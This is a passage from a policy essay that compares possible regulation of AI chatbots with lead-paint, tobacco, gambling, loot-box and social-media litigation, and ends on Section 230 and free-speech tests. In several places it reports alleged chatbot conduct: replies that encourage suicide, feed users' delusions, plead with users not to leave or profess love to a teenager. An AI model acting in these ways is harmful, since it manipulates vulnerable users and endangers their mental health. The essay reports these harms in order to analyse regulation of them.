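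Rhode Island's attorney general sued in 1999. The first jury couldn't agree. Before the second trial, the state dropped its negligence, strict liability and misrepresentation claims while trying unsuccessfully to avoid a jury. Only the nuisance claim went to the second jury, which found three companies liable in 2006. The clean-up would cost an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim* (2008).

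The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in 2008, for two reasons. First, a public right belongs to the community as a whole, like the right to clean air or a passable road. The court held that the poisoned children's injuries were private and, however numerous, did not add up to the loss of a public right. Second, a defendant must control the cause of the nuisance at the time of the harm. The paint companies had sold the paint long before, and landlords controlled the walls. The court acknowledged the children's suffering but said nuisance law offered no remedy for it.

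California's courts instead required proof that each company had promoted lead paint for indoor use while actually knowing that this would endanger children. The companies did not have to control the paint to be liable, but making it or failing to warn about it was not enough. After a trial without a jury, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund.

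The Court of Appeal upheld most of the ruling in 2017. The companies argued that the hazard resulted from neglectful owners, painters and the passage of time. The court replied that a company's conduct need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which under California law can include a very minor force that contributed to it. The evidence included a trade campaign that persuaded manufacturers to put labels promoting white lead on about 20 million windows and doors.

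The plaintiffs could not produce any advertisement from after 1950 in which the three companies promoted lead paint for indoor use, so the court removed houses built after that year from the order. A judge then reset the fund at $409 million, according to the County of Santa Clara. *Lead paint makers reach $305 million settlement* (Schneyer, 2019) reported that the companies settled in July 2019 for $305 million, payable over six years, without admitting wrongdoing.

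| Legal question | Rhode Island | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is safe housing a public right? | No, each child has a separate private injury | Yes, housing is a community resource |
| Must the company control the paint when it does harm? | Yes | No |
| What conduct creates liability? | None without control | Promoting indoor use with actual knowledge of the danger |
| What happened to the money? | The companies paid for no clean-up under the verdict | $1.15 billion became $305 million |

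The companies also fought the California judgment outside court. In 2018 they sponsored a ballot measure that would have cancelled the judgment and had taxpayers fund $3.9 billion of repairs through state bonds, but they later withdrew it. The settlement came nineteen years after the first filing, and the companies paid nothing until then.

California's result remains unusual. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, partly because the company didn't control the drugs after selling them. Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI may do better on that point, because OpenAI directs the servers that run ChatGPT and can change it at any time. Showing that a public right was violated is harder, because a court that follows Rhode Island could treat each user's delusions as a separate private injury, however many users were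 harmed.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* argues that tobacco companies lost because they knew the risks and hid them, and that the suits against AI companies follow the same structure. The comparison fairly describes what plaintiffs allege, but it is much less certain as a prediction, since OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis. Plaintiffs will need documents showing that the company knew more than it told the public about its chatbot's effects on those users.

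Chatbots have no equivalent of nicotine or lead that a laboratory can measure in the body. Doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood and compare it with the child's test scores, but an hour with a chatbot might involve algebra or talk about suicide. Lubin and colleagues describe a similar problem with social media, where outsiders cannot see what the algorithm showed each user. They think courts could require companies to open their data and experiments to monitoring as part of a settlement.

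Chatbots also differ from lead paint and cigarettes in their benefits. Paint makers already had lead-free pigments, so a ban cost households little, and few people now defend cigarettes as useful. A chatbot can teach, translate or comfort someone, sometimes in the same conversation in which it does harm, which is another reason to remove harmful features before banning whole products.

Raising the price is the strongest measure against smoking, but it is hard to apply to chatbots because many are free. A government could charge the company instead, but a charge per user, like the tobacco payments per cigarette, would give it no reason to make the product safer. Suppose the state instead charged the invented app's owner for each user who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The safer design would cost about $128 for each weekly case it prevented, so any higher charge would make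 it worth adopting. The state would have to run the detector that counts these users, because otherwise the company could cut its bill by making the detector worse.

A settlement about today's chatbots could also become outdated quickly. The 1998 tobacco agreement dealt with billboards and cartoon characters but did not cover e-cigarettes, which a new generation of teenagers then took up. The states had to sue the e-cigarette company Juul separately and settle those cases too. An agreement with OpenAI would therefore have to set limits on behaviour, such as how often any model discourages a suicidal user from seeking help, instead of naming a particular model.

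Finally, a chatbot's output consists of words, and tobacco and paint companies never had to defend a product like that. The California court gave the paint advertisements no free-speech protection, because promoting lead paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers was misleading. That reasoning could cover a company's claims that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, but it is much less clear that it covers the chatbot's replies.

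## What happened when gambling harm was left to individual responsibility?

The lead industry blamed careless parents, and tobacco companies told juries that smokers had accepted the risk. Gambling companies went further and helped turn individual responsibility into official policy in many countries. Chatbot break reminders rely on the same idea, that a well-informed user will stop in time.

### The responsible gambling model

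Under the "responsible gambling" model, the state licenses operators, and adults decide for themselves how much to bet. Operators tell customers about the risks and let them self-exclude, which means asking a company to refuse their bets for a fixed period. Advertisements urge players to stay in control, and helplines direct those who can't towards treatment, but the games change little.

The best-known academic model of responsible gambling is the Reno model, which psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. It gives duties to players, operators, health services, community groups and governments. In *Extending the RENO Model* (2015), Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues acknowledged that responsible gambling programmes emerged partly "to deflect government oversight and regulatory activity", and thanked several lotteries and an Australian clubs association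 for supporting the project. Hancock and Smith (2017) argue that the model gave governments an excuse for weak regulation.

The model's defenders have serious arguments, and industry money doesn't make the model wrong. In *Gambling Control and Public Health*, Shaffer, Blaszczynski and Ladouceur (2020) responded to researchers who wanted gambling treated more like tobacco. They estimated that about 0.6% of people had a gambling disorder and said this share had barely changed in the United States since the 1970s, although gambling had expanded greatly. Most people with the disorder had other mental health problems first. They concluded that addiction depends on the relationship between a person and an activity, and that limiting gambling on health grounds could also justify limits on sugar or video games.

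The American surveys they cite for that stable rate date from 2008 or earlier, before most people could bet on a phone. A count of disorders also leaves out much of the harm. *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* reports that in the Australian state of Victoria, people not classed as high-risk or problem gamblers experienced 70% of the harms that gamblers reported. In the same state, 6.1% of adults said that someone else's gambling had harmed them.

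### Messages compared with limits

Four large British gambling companies set up the Senet Group in 2014, and a year later it launched the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". In *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (2021), van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues used Entman's account of framing to analyse the group's material. The group presented harm as the problem of a vulnerable minority, blamed it on their weaknesses and recommended self-control. The slogan's original design printed "FUN" in larger letters than the final "STOP".

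In an early experiment with football fans, participants accepted 41.3% of the bets offered when the slogan was on screen and 37.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues report that a second study, with higher stakes and more realistic tasks, found either no benefit or an increase in the share of money people bet. In 2018 the advertising regulator rejected the group's claim that its campaign reduced harm.

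Limits on the product have better support. In a 2005 study, Louise Sharpe, Blaszczynski (who co-wrote the Reno model) and colleagues recruited 779 people in Sydney's pubs and clubs and tested gambling machines modified to run more slowly, refuse high-value banknotes, or cut the maximum bet from A$10 to A$1. Only the lower maximum looked likely to help problem gamblers. People who played machines with the A$1 limit lost less, played for less time, and drank and smoked less.

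The Sydney study could not show whether players would make up for it elsewhere. Norway provides some evidence. It removed all its slot machines in 2007 and later allowed only state-run machines with compulsory loss limits. Gambling and calls to the national helpline fell, and researchers found little sign that players had moved to other games. The limits have to be compulsory, though, because players who choose their own may set them very high and then play up to them, as Shaffer and colleagues warn.

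The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, an international group of researchers, estimated in 2024 that 448 million adults gamble in ways that involve some risk and that 80 million have a gambling disorder, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lancet Commission*. About 16% of adults who use online casinos or slots may have a disorder, compared with about 9% of those who bet on sport. This gap is hard to explain by willpower alone, though it doesn't prove that slots are more addictive, because people with a disorder may seek them out. The commission wants governments to put health before gambling revenue and to end industry funding of research, treatment and policy work.

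### Britain from 2005 to the levy

Before the Gambling Act 2005, British operators could meet existing demand for gambling but were not supposed to stimulate it. The act let licensed operators advertise far more widely. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which also promotes the leisure industries, has led gambling policy throughout.

| Measure | Who led | What changed |
|---|---|---|
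| Gambling Act 2005 | DCMS | Wider advertising, with a new Gambling Commission to license operators |
| Betting machine limit, April 2019 | DCMS | The maximum stake fell from £100 to £2 |
| White paper, April 2023 | DCMS | Plans for online stake limits, financial checks and a levy |
| Online slot limits, April and May 2025 | DCMS, with the Gambling Commission enforcing | £5 a spin for adults, £2 for those aged 18 to 24 |
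| Compulsory levy, April 2025 | DCMS, with health and research bodies spending the money | Operators pay up to 1.1% of what they keep after paying winnings |

Until the government cut the maximum stake to £2 in 2019, players in betting shops could stake £100 every 20 seconds on gaming machines. The Treasury raised the tax on online gaming at the same time to replace the revenue it expected to lose from the cut. William Hill then announced that it would close about 700 shops, which suggests it had depended heavily on stakes above £2.

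Online slots had no legal stake limit for another six years. DCMS's *Government response to consultation on proposals* (2024) justified a limit by the risks of high stakes and the need to treat online and physical gambling alike. DCMS didn't need a new act of Parliament because it could make the limit a condition of the licence that every online casino must hold. Operators still took more from online slots in the following months than a year earlier, though they might have taken even more without the limit. DCMS has promised a review within five years, according to the government's regulatory watchdog, RPC (2024). In July 2026 the Gambling Commission also decided to introduce financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers, in stages (Dawson, 2026).

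The levy replaced voluntary donations, most of which went to the charity GambleAware. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* gives the split as 50% for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research, so roughly £60 million, £36 million and £24 million. In England, the health service commissions treatment and the health department's prevention office runs prevention. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, leads research.

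Health officials now have their own funding, but DCMS still decides what the industry may sell. The government plans to abolish NHS England, and SBC News (2026) reports that treatment charities don't know what will follow. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that research questions will be independent of the industry. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025) reports that academics and campaigners complained that the call for a £10 million levy-funded research centre was "industry-friendly".

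### American sports betting

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a 1992 law that had stopped most states from authorising sports betting. Almost 40 states have since legalised it, each with its own regulator, usually a gaming commission or the state lottery. No federal agency supervises the market as a health matter. Most states kept the responsible gambling model, with self-exclusion lists and a helpline number in advertisements.

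States also gained a reason to want more betting. New York takes 51% of online operators' sports betting revenue, compared with Nevada's 6.75%, and raises more than $1 billion a year from it. A state that raises that much from losing bets is in much the same position as the states that defended Philip Morris's finances in 2003.

States legalised betting at different times, so researchers can compare states where it was legal with states where it wasn't yet. Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio used credit records for about seven million Americans. The average credit score fell by only about 0.3% after legalisation, but where people could bet online, bankruptcies rose by roughly 28% and debts sent to collection agencies by about 8%. Bankruptcy is rare, so the extra cases are a small share of the population. These results are consistent with betting seriously harming a minority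 of people, some of whom may have been betting illegally before.

Evidence on help-seeking is less direct. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that internet searches for help with gambling addiction were about 23% higher than expected between the 2018 ruling and June 2024. The helpline advertisements could have caused some of that increase, which would count as a success for the responsible gambling model.

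Companies can also seek more favorable regulation. Since 2025, Kalshi and other "prediction markets" have sold contracts on sports results, arguing that the contracts fall under federal commodities law and outside state gambling rules.

### Loot boxes in Belgium and Britain

Loot boxes are random rewards that players buy in video games, such as a chest that may contain a rare weapon or nothing useful. They are a closer comparison for chatbots than casinos are, because they are software that foreign companies sell through app stores and change at will.

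Belgium's gambling regulator announced in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke gambling law and that companies selling them could be prosecuted. In 2022 the researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there and found that 82 still sold them. Karhulahti (2022), who oversaw the review of Xiao's paper, warned in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* against calling the ban a failure when nobody had properly enforced it. He pointed out that Finland requires cyclists to wear helmets but doesn't fine those who don't, and that helmet use there slowly rose from 35% to 60%.

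In December 2024 the regulator admitted that the ban "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A month later, an Antwerp court held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal. The parties settled before the EU's highest court could rule on the questions the Belgian court had sent it.

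Britain, by contrast, decided in 2022 that loot boxes were not gambling under the Gambling Act 2005. The government found an association between loot boxes and gambling harm, but no proof that one caused the other. It left the matter to Ukie, the games industry's trade body, which published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to comply.

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after the deadline. Among the games with loot boxes:

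- none asked for a parent's explicit consent before letting under-18s buy them
- 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes
- 8.6% consistently gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found

Every game that had broken the rules before the deadline was still breaking them months later, although the researchers had sent Ukie and Apple the evidence. Mobilegamer.biz reported that Ukie questioned the researchers' motives and methods. That criticism became harder to defend on 4 December 2026, when DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) announced that research commissioned by the government had found that the industry's protections had "not been fully effective".

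In that research, 45% of 2,493 schoolchildren aged 11 to 17 said they had spent money on loot boxes or similar items in the past year. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) notes that the figure includes in-game currency and comes from a convenience sample, so the national rate may differ. About a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes or the related currency, which makes parental consent a poor basis for policy.

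The government responded with another plan led by Ukie. It is due in late January 2027, and ministers will consider legislation if progress is slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*). Stronger measures are coming from elsewhere. Since June 2026, the European age-rating body PEGI has rated newly submitted games with paid random items suitable only from age 16. The EU's Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban games from selling loot boxes to under-18s (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*).

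Belgium and Britain chose opposite framings, but most of the leading games with loot boxes broke the rules in both countries. Neither had an authority that regularly checked thousands of games and punished the companies responsible.

### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot's break reminder is similar to a responsible gambling message. The nearest evidence comes from an online slots site that began showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths reported in 2014 that 45 of nearly 12,000 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there, compared with 5 of about 11,000 before the site introduced the message. The message worked, but in fewer than one in 200 sessions. California's three-hour reminder for minors may do better or worse, but legislators have little reason to expect much from it. Banning emotional appeals to users who are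 leaving, or turning off by default the features that build attachment, would be closer to a stake limit.

Research funding raises a similar problem. OpenAI helped run some of the largest studies of emotional dependence on chatbots, and in late 2025 it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside work on AI and mental health. Only the companies hold the necessary data, so barring them from research would mean less research. A levy could pay for independent studies if companies also had to share their data, but it would do little to change the products. The company behind the invented companion app would owe the same amount whichever design it used. At Britain's top rate of 1.1%, the app would need revenue of about $182 million a year before its levy equalled the $2 million cost of the safer design.

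Most chatbots don't make money the way gambling does. A gambling company earns more when a customer loses more, while a heavy user on a flat subscription can cost a chatbot company more in computing than they pay. Advertising narrows that difference, because a company that sells ads earns more when users spend more time. Gambling losses also appear in bank records, which is how Hollenbeck and colleagues could measure them, and a regulator can cap a stake with a single number, but nobody has an equivalent number for attachment to a chatbot. A companion app that sold random rewards, such as collectible pictures of its characters, would be an exception, because loot box rules could apply to it directly.

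Britain could also write its slot limit into existing gambling licences, but chatbot companies don't need a licence. Regulators would probably depend on app stores instead, as Bernstein suggests for companion apps whose developers are abroad. Apple did not act after Xiao and Lund sent it their evidence, which is a reason to make any duty on app stores legally binding.

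## What have the social media cases and online safety laws produced?

Loot box rules failed in Belgium and Britain largely because nobody enforced them. In the United States, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now under a court order that limits how long teenagers can use its apps and assigns an outside auditor to check compliance. The order came after Meta lost two cases at trial and settled another in its second week.

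### From content to design

American law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so a family that blames Instagram for a daughter's eating disorder will usually lose if it sues over the posts. Lawyers therefore sued over features the companies built themselves. Infinite scroll keeps loading new posts, so the user never reaches a natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video before the user chooses it. Notifications draw people back after they have left, and one that arrives at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever the message contains.

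The companies reply that people scroll for hours only because the posts interest them, so the harm still comes from content. Courts have increasingly let juries decide. In April 2026 Massachusetts' highest court ruled that the federal liability shield does not automatically cover claims about a platform's design, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

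Thousands of families and school districts have sued, the families over their children's injuries and the districts over the cost of counselling and disrupted classes. Of the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, 33 brought a joint case in federal court and nine sued in their own states' courts. In June 2026 a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to decide the joint case without a trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found genuine disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13.

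### Three outcomes

| | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | New Mexico v. Meta | Meta's settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Negligence | Consumer protection, then public nuisance | Mainly consumer protection and children's privacy |
| Proof | The companies' conduct was a substantial factor in one woman's injuries | Unlawful business practices, then harm to a public right | None, because Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing |
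| Decision-maker | A Los Angeles jury | A jury for the penalties, a judge for the nuisance order | The parties, with a federal judge's approval |
| Remedy | $6 million | $375 million in penalties and $567 million for abatement | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, and limits on teenagers' use |
| Status | Meta appealed in July | Meta said it would appeal the nuisance order | The judge entered the judgment on 26 August |

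The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Meta argued that her troubles came from her family life. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harming her, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). More than this $6 million is at stake, because if 2,000 other plaintiffs won the same amount, the companies would owe $12 billion.

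New Mexico alleged that Meta presented its apps as safe for children while hiding internal concerns about sexual exploitation, according to PYMNTS. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The penalties totaled $375 million, or 75,000 violations at the law's maximum of $5,000 each. One juror told reporters that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers were affected and then chose the maximum penalty for each.

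Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's addictive algorithms, and an environment that connected children with predators, were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026). He also ordered changes to the platforms, which the parties were still litigating. The nuisance finding may be vulnerable on appeal, because Rhode Island's Supreme Court had refused to treat poisoned children's injuries as harm to a public right. Florida can still cite the ruling in its nuisance claim against OpenAI.

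New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was not fully satisfied. He complained that the state had not updated its consumer protection act since 1970 and that the people who wrote it never imagined companies as large as Meta.

### What Meta agreed to

The trial of the joint case opened on 18 August with four states as the test plaintiffs. Lawyers questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about how few people used one of the app's safety features (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). The states had also obtained Meta's own research and messages through discovery, according to the privacy group EPIC. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

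By default, a teenager can now spend at most two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also:

- silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
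- hide like counts by default and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total
- respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- learn to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart within a year, without demanding government identification

Meta has several months to introduce most of these changes. The daily limit resembles Norway's compulsory loss limits for gamblers, and the interruptions resemble the pop-up messages that rarely got slot players to stop. Meta kept infinite scroll, the feature campaigners had attacked most often, and autoplay, though it must show teenagers a clear option to turn autoplay off. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that neither side gets everything it wants in a voluntary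 settlement.

The judge worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them, but she declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak", the Daily Journal reported. Meetali Jain, the executive director of Tech Justice Law, objects that the deal relies on parents to police features that the company could have designed differently.

An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will check Meta's compliance and report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. The auditor can inspect Meta's data, systems and internal messages. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The public will get summaries, but the full reports appear to be confidential.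 Most of the terms last ten years, and only the governments and the courts can enforce them.

Meta guaranteed $12.2 billion over ten years, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. Minnesota will get at least $214 million, about $37 per resident. New Mexico's two awards come to about $440 per resident, but the state has to defend them on appeal, whereas Minnesota's first payment was due within weeks.

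According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the agreement lists permitted uses for the money but makes none of them compulsory. The suggestions include expanding the national suicide helpline. Massachusetts will put part of its share into its general budget. The states could therefore spend the money on unrelated purposes, as they did with most of the tobacco money.

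### The clause about rivals

Roughly $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules and accept comparable payments. They could do so through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary action. If they do, Meta would pay the extra money, cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The clause deals with the competitive pressure that Bernstein describes among chatbot companies. Meta's deal lets it hold back its strictest limits until its rivals are bound too. The deal also gives Meta a reason to lobby for laws against those rivals. Within hours of settling, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to follow. A new app can affect the terms if it is similar to these services, has at least five million teenage users and they use it for at least 30 minutes a day over four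 months. A companion chatbot probably isn't similar enough to count, so teenagers could spend their evenings on a chatbot instead of Instagram without affecting the terms.

### Measuring whether harm falls

An auditor can confirm that Meta turned off notifications at night without learning whether teenagers slept better. Before any of these cases had ended, Lubin and colleagues published a proposal for a court-supervised system to measure effects like this.

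The cases and laws start from a gap between the amount of harmful content that companies report and the amount of harm that users report. Facebook reported that only 0.08% of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying, while a survey found that 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been bullied in the previous week. These figures can both be true, because a teenager who sees 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and 0.08% of those is about one. Companies' definitions also leave out much of what users find harmful. Instagram's survey of the same age group found that 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance within a week and that 8% had seen content showing or encouraging self-harm.

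Under the proposal, a court would appoint a group of outside experts and order the company to fund their work. The company would have to disclose the goals it sets for its product teams and the results of its experiments, and add measures of harm to those experiments. It would also keep a "holdout" group of users who receive no new features for six or twelve months, apart from changes that would be unethical to withhold.

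If 13% of teenagers in the holdout group still report unwanted sexual advances a year later, compared with 10% of everyone else, the company's changes have probably helped. If both groups fall to 10%, the cause is more likely to lie outside the company, such as better policing. The comparison is imperfect because teenagers in the holdout group talk to friends who have the new features. It also does not measure the platform's overall effect on people, since the holdout group still uses the platform.

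Researchers outside the company would survey users repeatedly and compare platforms, paying particular attention to the most engaged 1% or 0.1% of users, whose problems an average would hide. They would publish only combined figures, and personal data would stay on the company's systems.

| | Lubin and colleagues' proposal | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Independent researchers who report to the court | An auditor who reports to a committee of attorneys general |
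| Main question | Are users' bad experiences becoming rarer? | Has Meta carried out the agreed changes? |
| Experiments | Disclosure of results, and a holdout group | The auditor can see internal data, but the announced terms include no holdout group |
| Comparison with rivals | Regular surveys across platforms | None, though payments depend on rivals' rules |
| Publication | Regular public results | Public summaries of confidential audits |

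The settlement creates a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American, and Meta has said the foundation will use data from users who consent (IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*). People who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a random holdout group would provide. Like Lubin and colleagues, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the company's own account.

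### Rules written in advance

The states began investigating Instagram in 2021 and got their order, which binds one company, five years later. Britain and Australia passed laws that bind whole classes of service without anyone first having to prove an injury.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and harm to children. Since July 2025 they have had to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta the maximum would be about $20 billion, more than the whole American settlement. By the end of 2025 the largest fine Ofcom had imposed was £1 million, against a pornography company.

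In the three months after the age checks began, visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third, according to Ofcom, and the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. These figures don't show how many of the missing visitors were children, adults who disliked the checks, or people who had switched to a VPN.

The British act covers only some chatbots because Parliament wrote it for services that carry other people's content. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the act covers a chatbot if users can share its output or characters with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. Character.AI is covered because its users create characters for others to chat with. A private companion app with none of these features is not covered, even if its replies are dangerous. In February 2026 the government said it would extend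 the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would still leave out most emotional manipulation, which is not illegal content.

Australia chose a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children kept off the platforms may be much smaller, because a child may have several accounts and can open another. In March the regulator reported that many under-16s still had accounts and that it was investigating five platforms over possible breaches.

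The effects on mental health will take longer to appear. The regulator's evaluation will follow more than 4,000 young people and their families for at least two years. A comparison group will be hard to find because the law took effect nationwide on the same day. The age limit does not cover companion chatbots, but separate Australian codes, in force since March 2026, require chatbot operators to keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors.

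### A dispute the juries did not settle

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the best-known case for blaming social media, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in several countries from the early 2010s as smartphones and social media replaced time spent with friends. In Haidt's account, the harm falls on groups as well as individuals. A girl who quits Instagram alone may feel worse because her friends are still there, so experiments in which individuals quit may understate the benefit of everyone quitting.

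The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that large studies have mostly found small or mixed associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media differently. Two trends that rise together can also have separate causes. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences similarly concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

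Better-designed studies find modest effects. Economists compared American colleges that got Facebook early with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.09 standard deviations. In another study, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks reported higher well-being, by a similar amount. These studies provide little evidence about which people social media harms most.

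None of the three outcomes required anyone to decide whether social media caused the national rise in teenage depression. K.G.M.'s jurors decided whether two companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's illness, using her records and testimony about her life. They heard experts disagree about the general science, and ten of the twelve sided with her. In New Mexico, the jury could decide the penalties by comparing what Meta told the public with what its own staff had written. Meta's settlement contains no finding. Judge Biedscheid came closest to ruling on a population, but he had to find only that harm in New Mexico was more likely than not. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence that social media caused the national rise, and Haidt's critics can accept them all without changing their minds.

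### What carries over to chatbots

Plaintiffs can make the same design argument about a companion app that pleads with users not to leave, sends messages at night or sets no limit on use by children. Internal documents may be just as important, as they were in the states' case against Meta. Jennifer King of Stanford University sees the settlement as a warning to AI developers that they won't get the five to seven years that social media companies took over protections for teenagers. A clause like the one about Meta's rivals could also address OpenAI's complaint that states should make policy for the whole industry.

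A time limit might help a teenager whose chatbot companion is crowding out friends and sleep. It would not prevent harm from a reply that gives a wrong dose or encourages suicide, because either takes less than a minute to read. Rules limited to teenagers would also not protect the adults who make up most of the invented app's users.

The largest difference between chatbots and social media is that a chatbot writes its own output. Meta can say that a user wrote a cruel comment, but OpenAI cannot say that about ChatGPT's replies, so chatbot companies have less reason to expect protection under laws that limit liability for other people's content. However, plaintiffs can't separate design from content as neatly with a chatbot. They could challenge Instagram's notifications without challenging the posts, but a court that ordered a company to train its chatbot differently would also be changing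 what the chatbot writes.

Proof may be easier with AI companions than with social media, because a feed leaves no record as useful as a chat log. Lubin and colleagues' holdout group would also work better, because most people use a companion alone, so one user's new features barely affect other users. A company could keep a random group of users on an older model and compare their bad experiences with everyone else's. The older model might be the more dangerous one, as GPT-4o was in OpenAI's own tests, so the experts would need a rule for ending the comparison early.

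## Which measures survive free-speech and preemption challenges?

If a court orders a company to retrain its chatbot, the company can argue that the order restricts speech. American companies can also invoke Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. A third defence is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Trump administration is trying to use preemption against state AI laws.

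### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone who helped create or develop the information counts as its provider, so the law does not protect a company's own content.

A federal appeals court applied that distinction to the flat-sharing site Roommates.com in 2008. The site made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped develop the resulting profiles and could be sued over them, but not over comments that users wrote freely in an open box.

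At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 immunity would not cover text that an AI writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said it does not cover generative AI. Defenders of immunity answer that a model builds its replies from other people's text and a user's prompt, much as a search engine builds a summary. That argument is stronger when a chatbot summarises a web page than when it tells a teenager that it loves him.

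Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss the Garcia case. OpenAI has listed it among its defences in the Raine case, and no appeals court appears to have settled whether it covers such claims. Massachusetts' highest court let design claims over Instagram proceed, and a court that accepted OpenAI's defence might still do the same.

### How strictly courts review a rule

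The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as laws, because the Supreme Court has treated an award as government action since 1964. Judges use three main tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most rules that depend on what speech says. The government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and it usually loses.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on noise. The rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.
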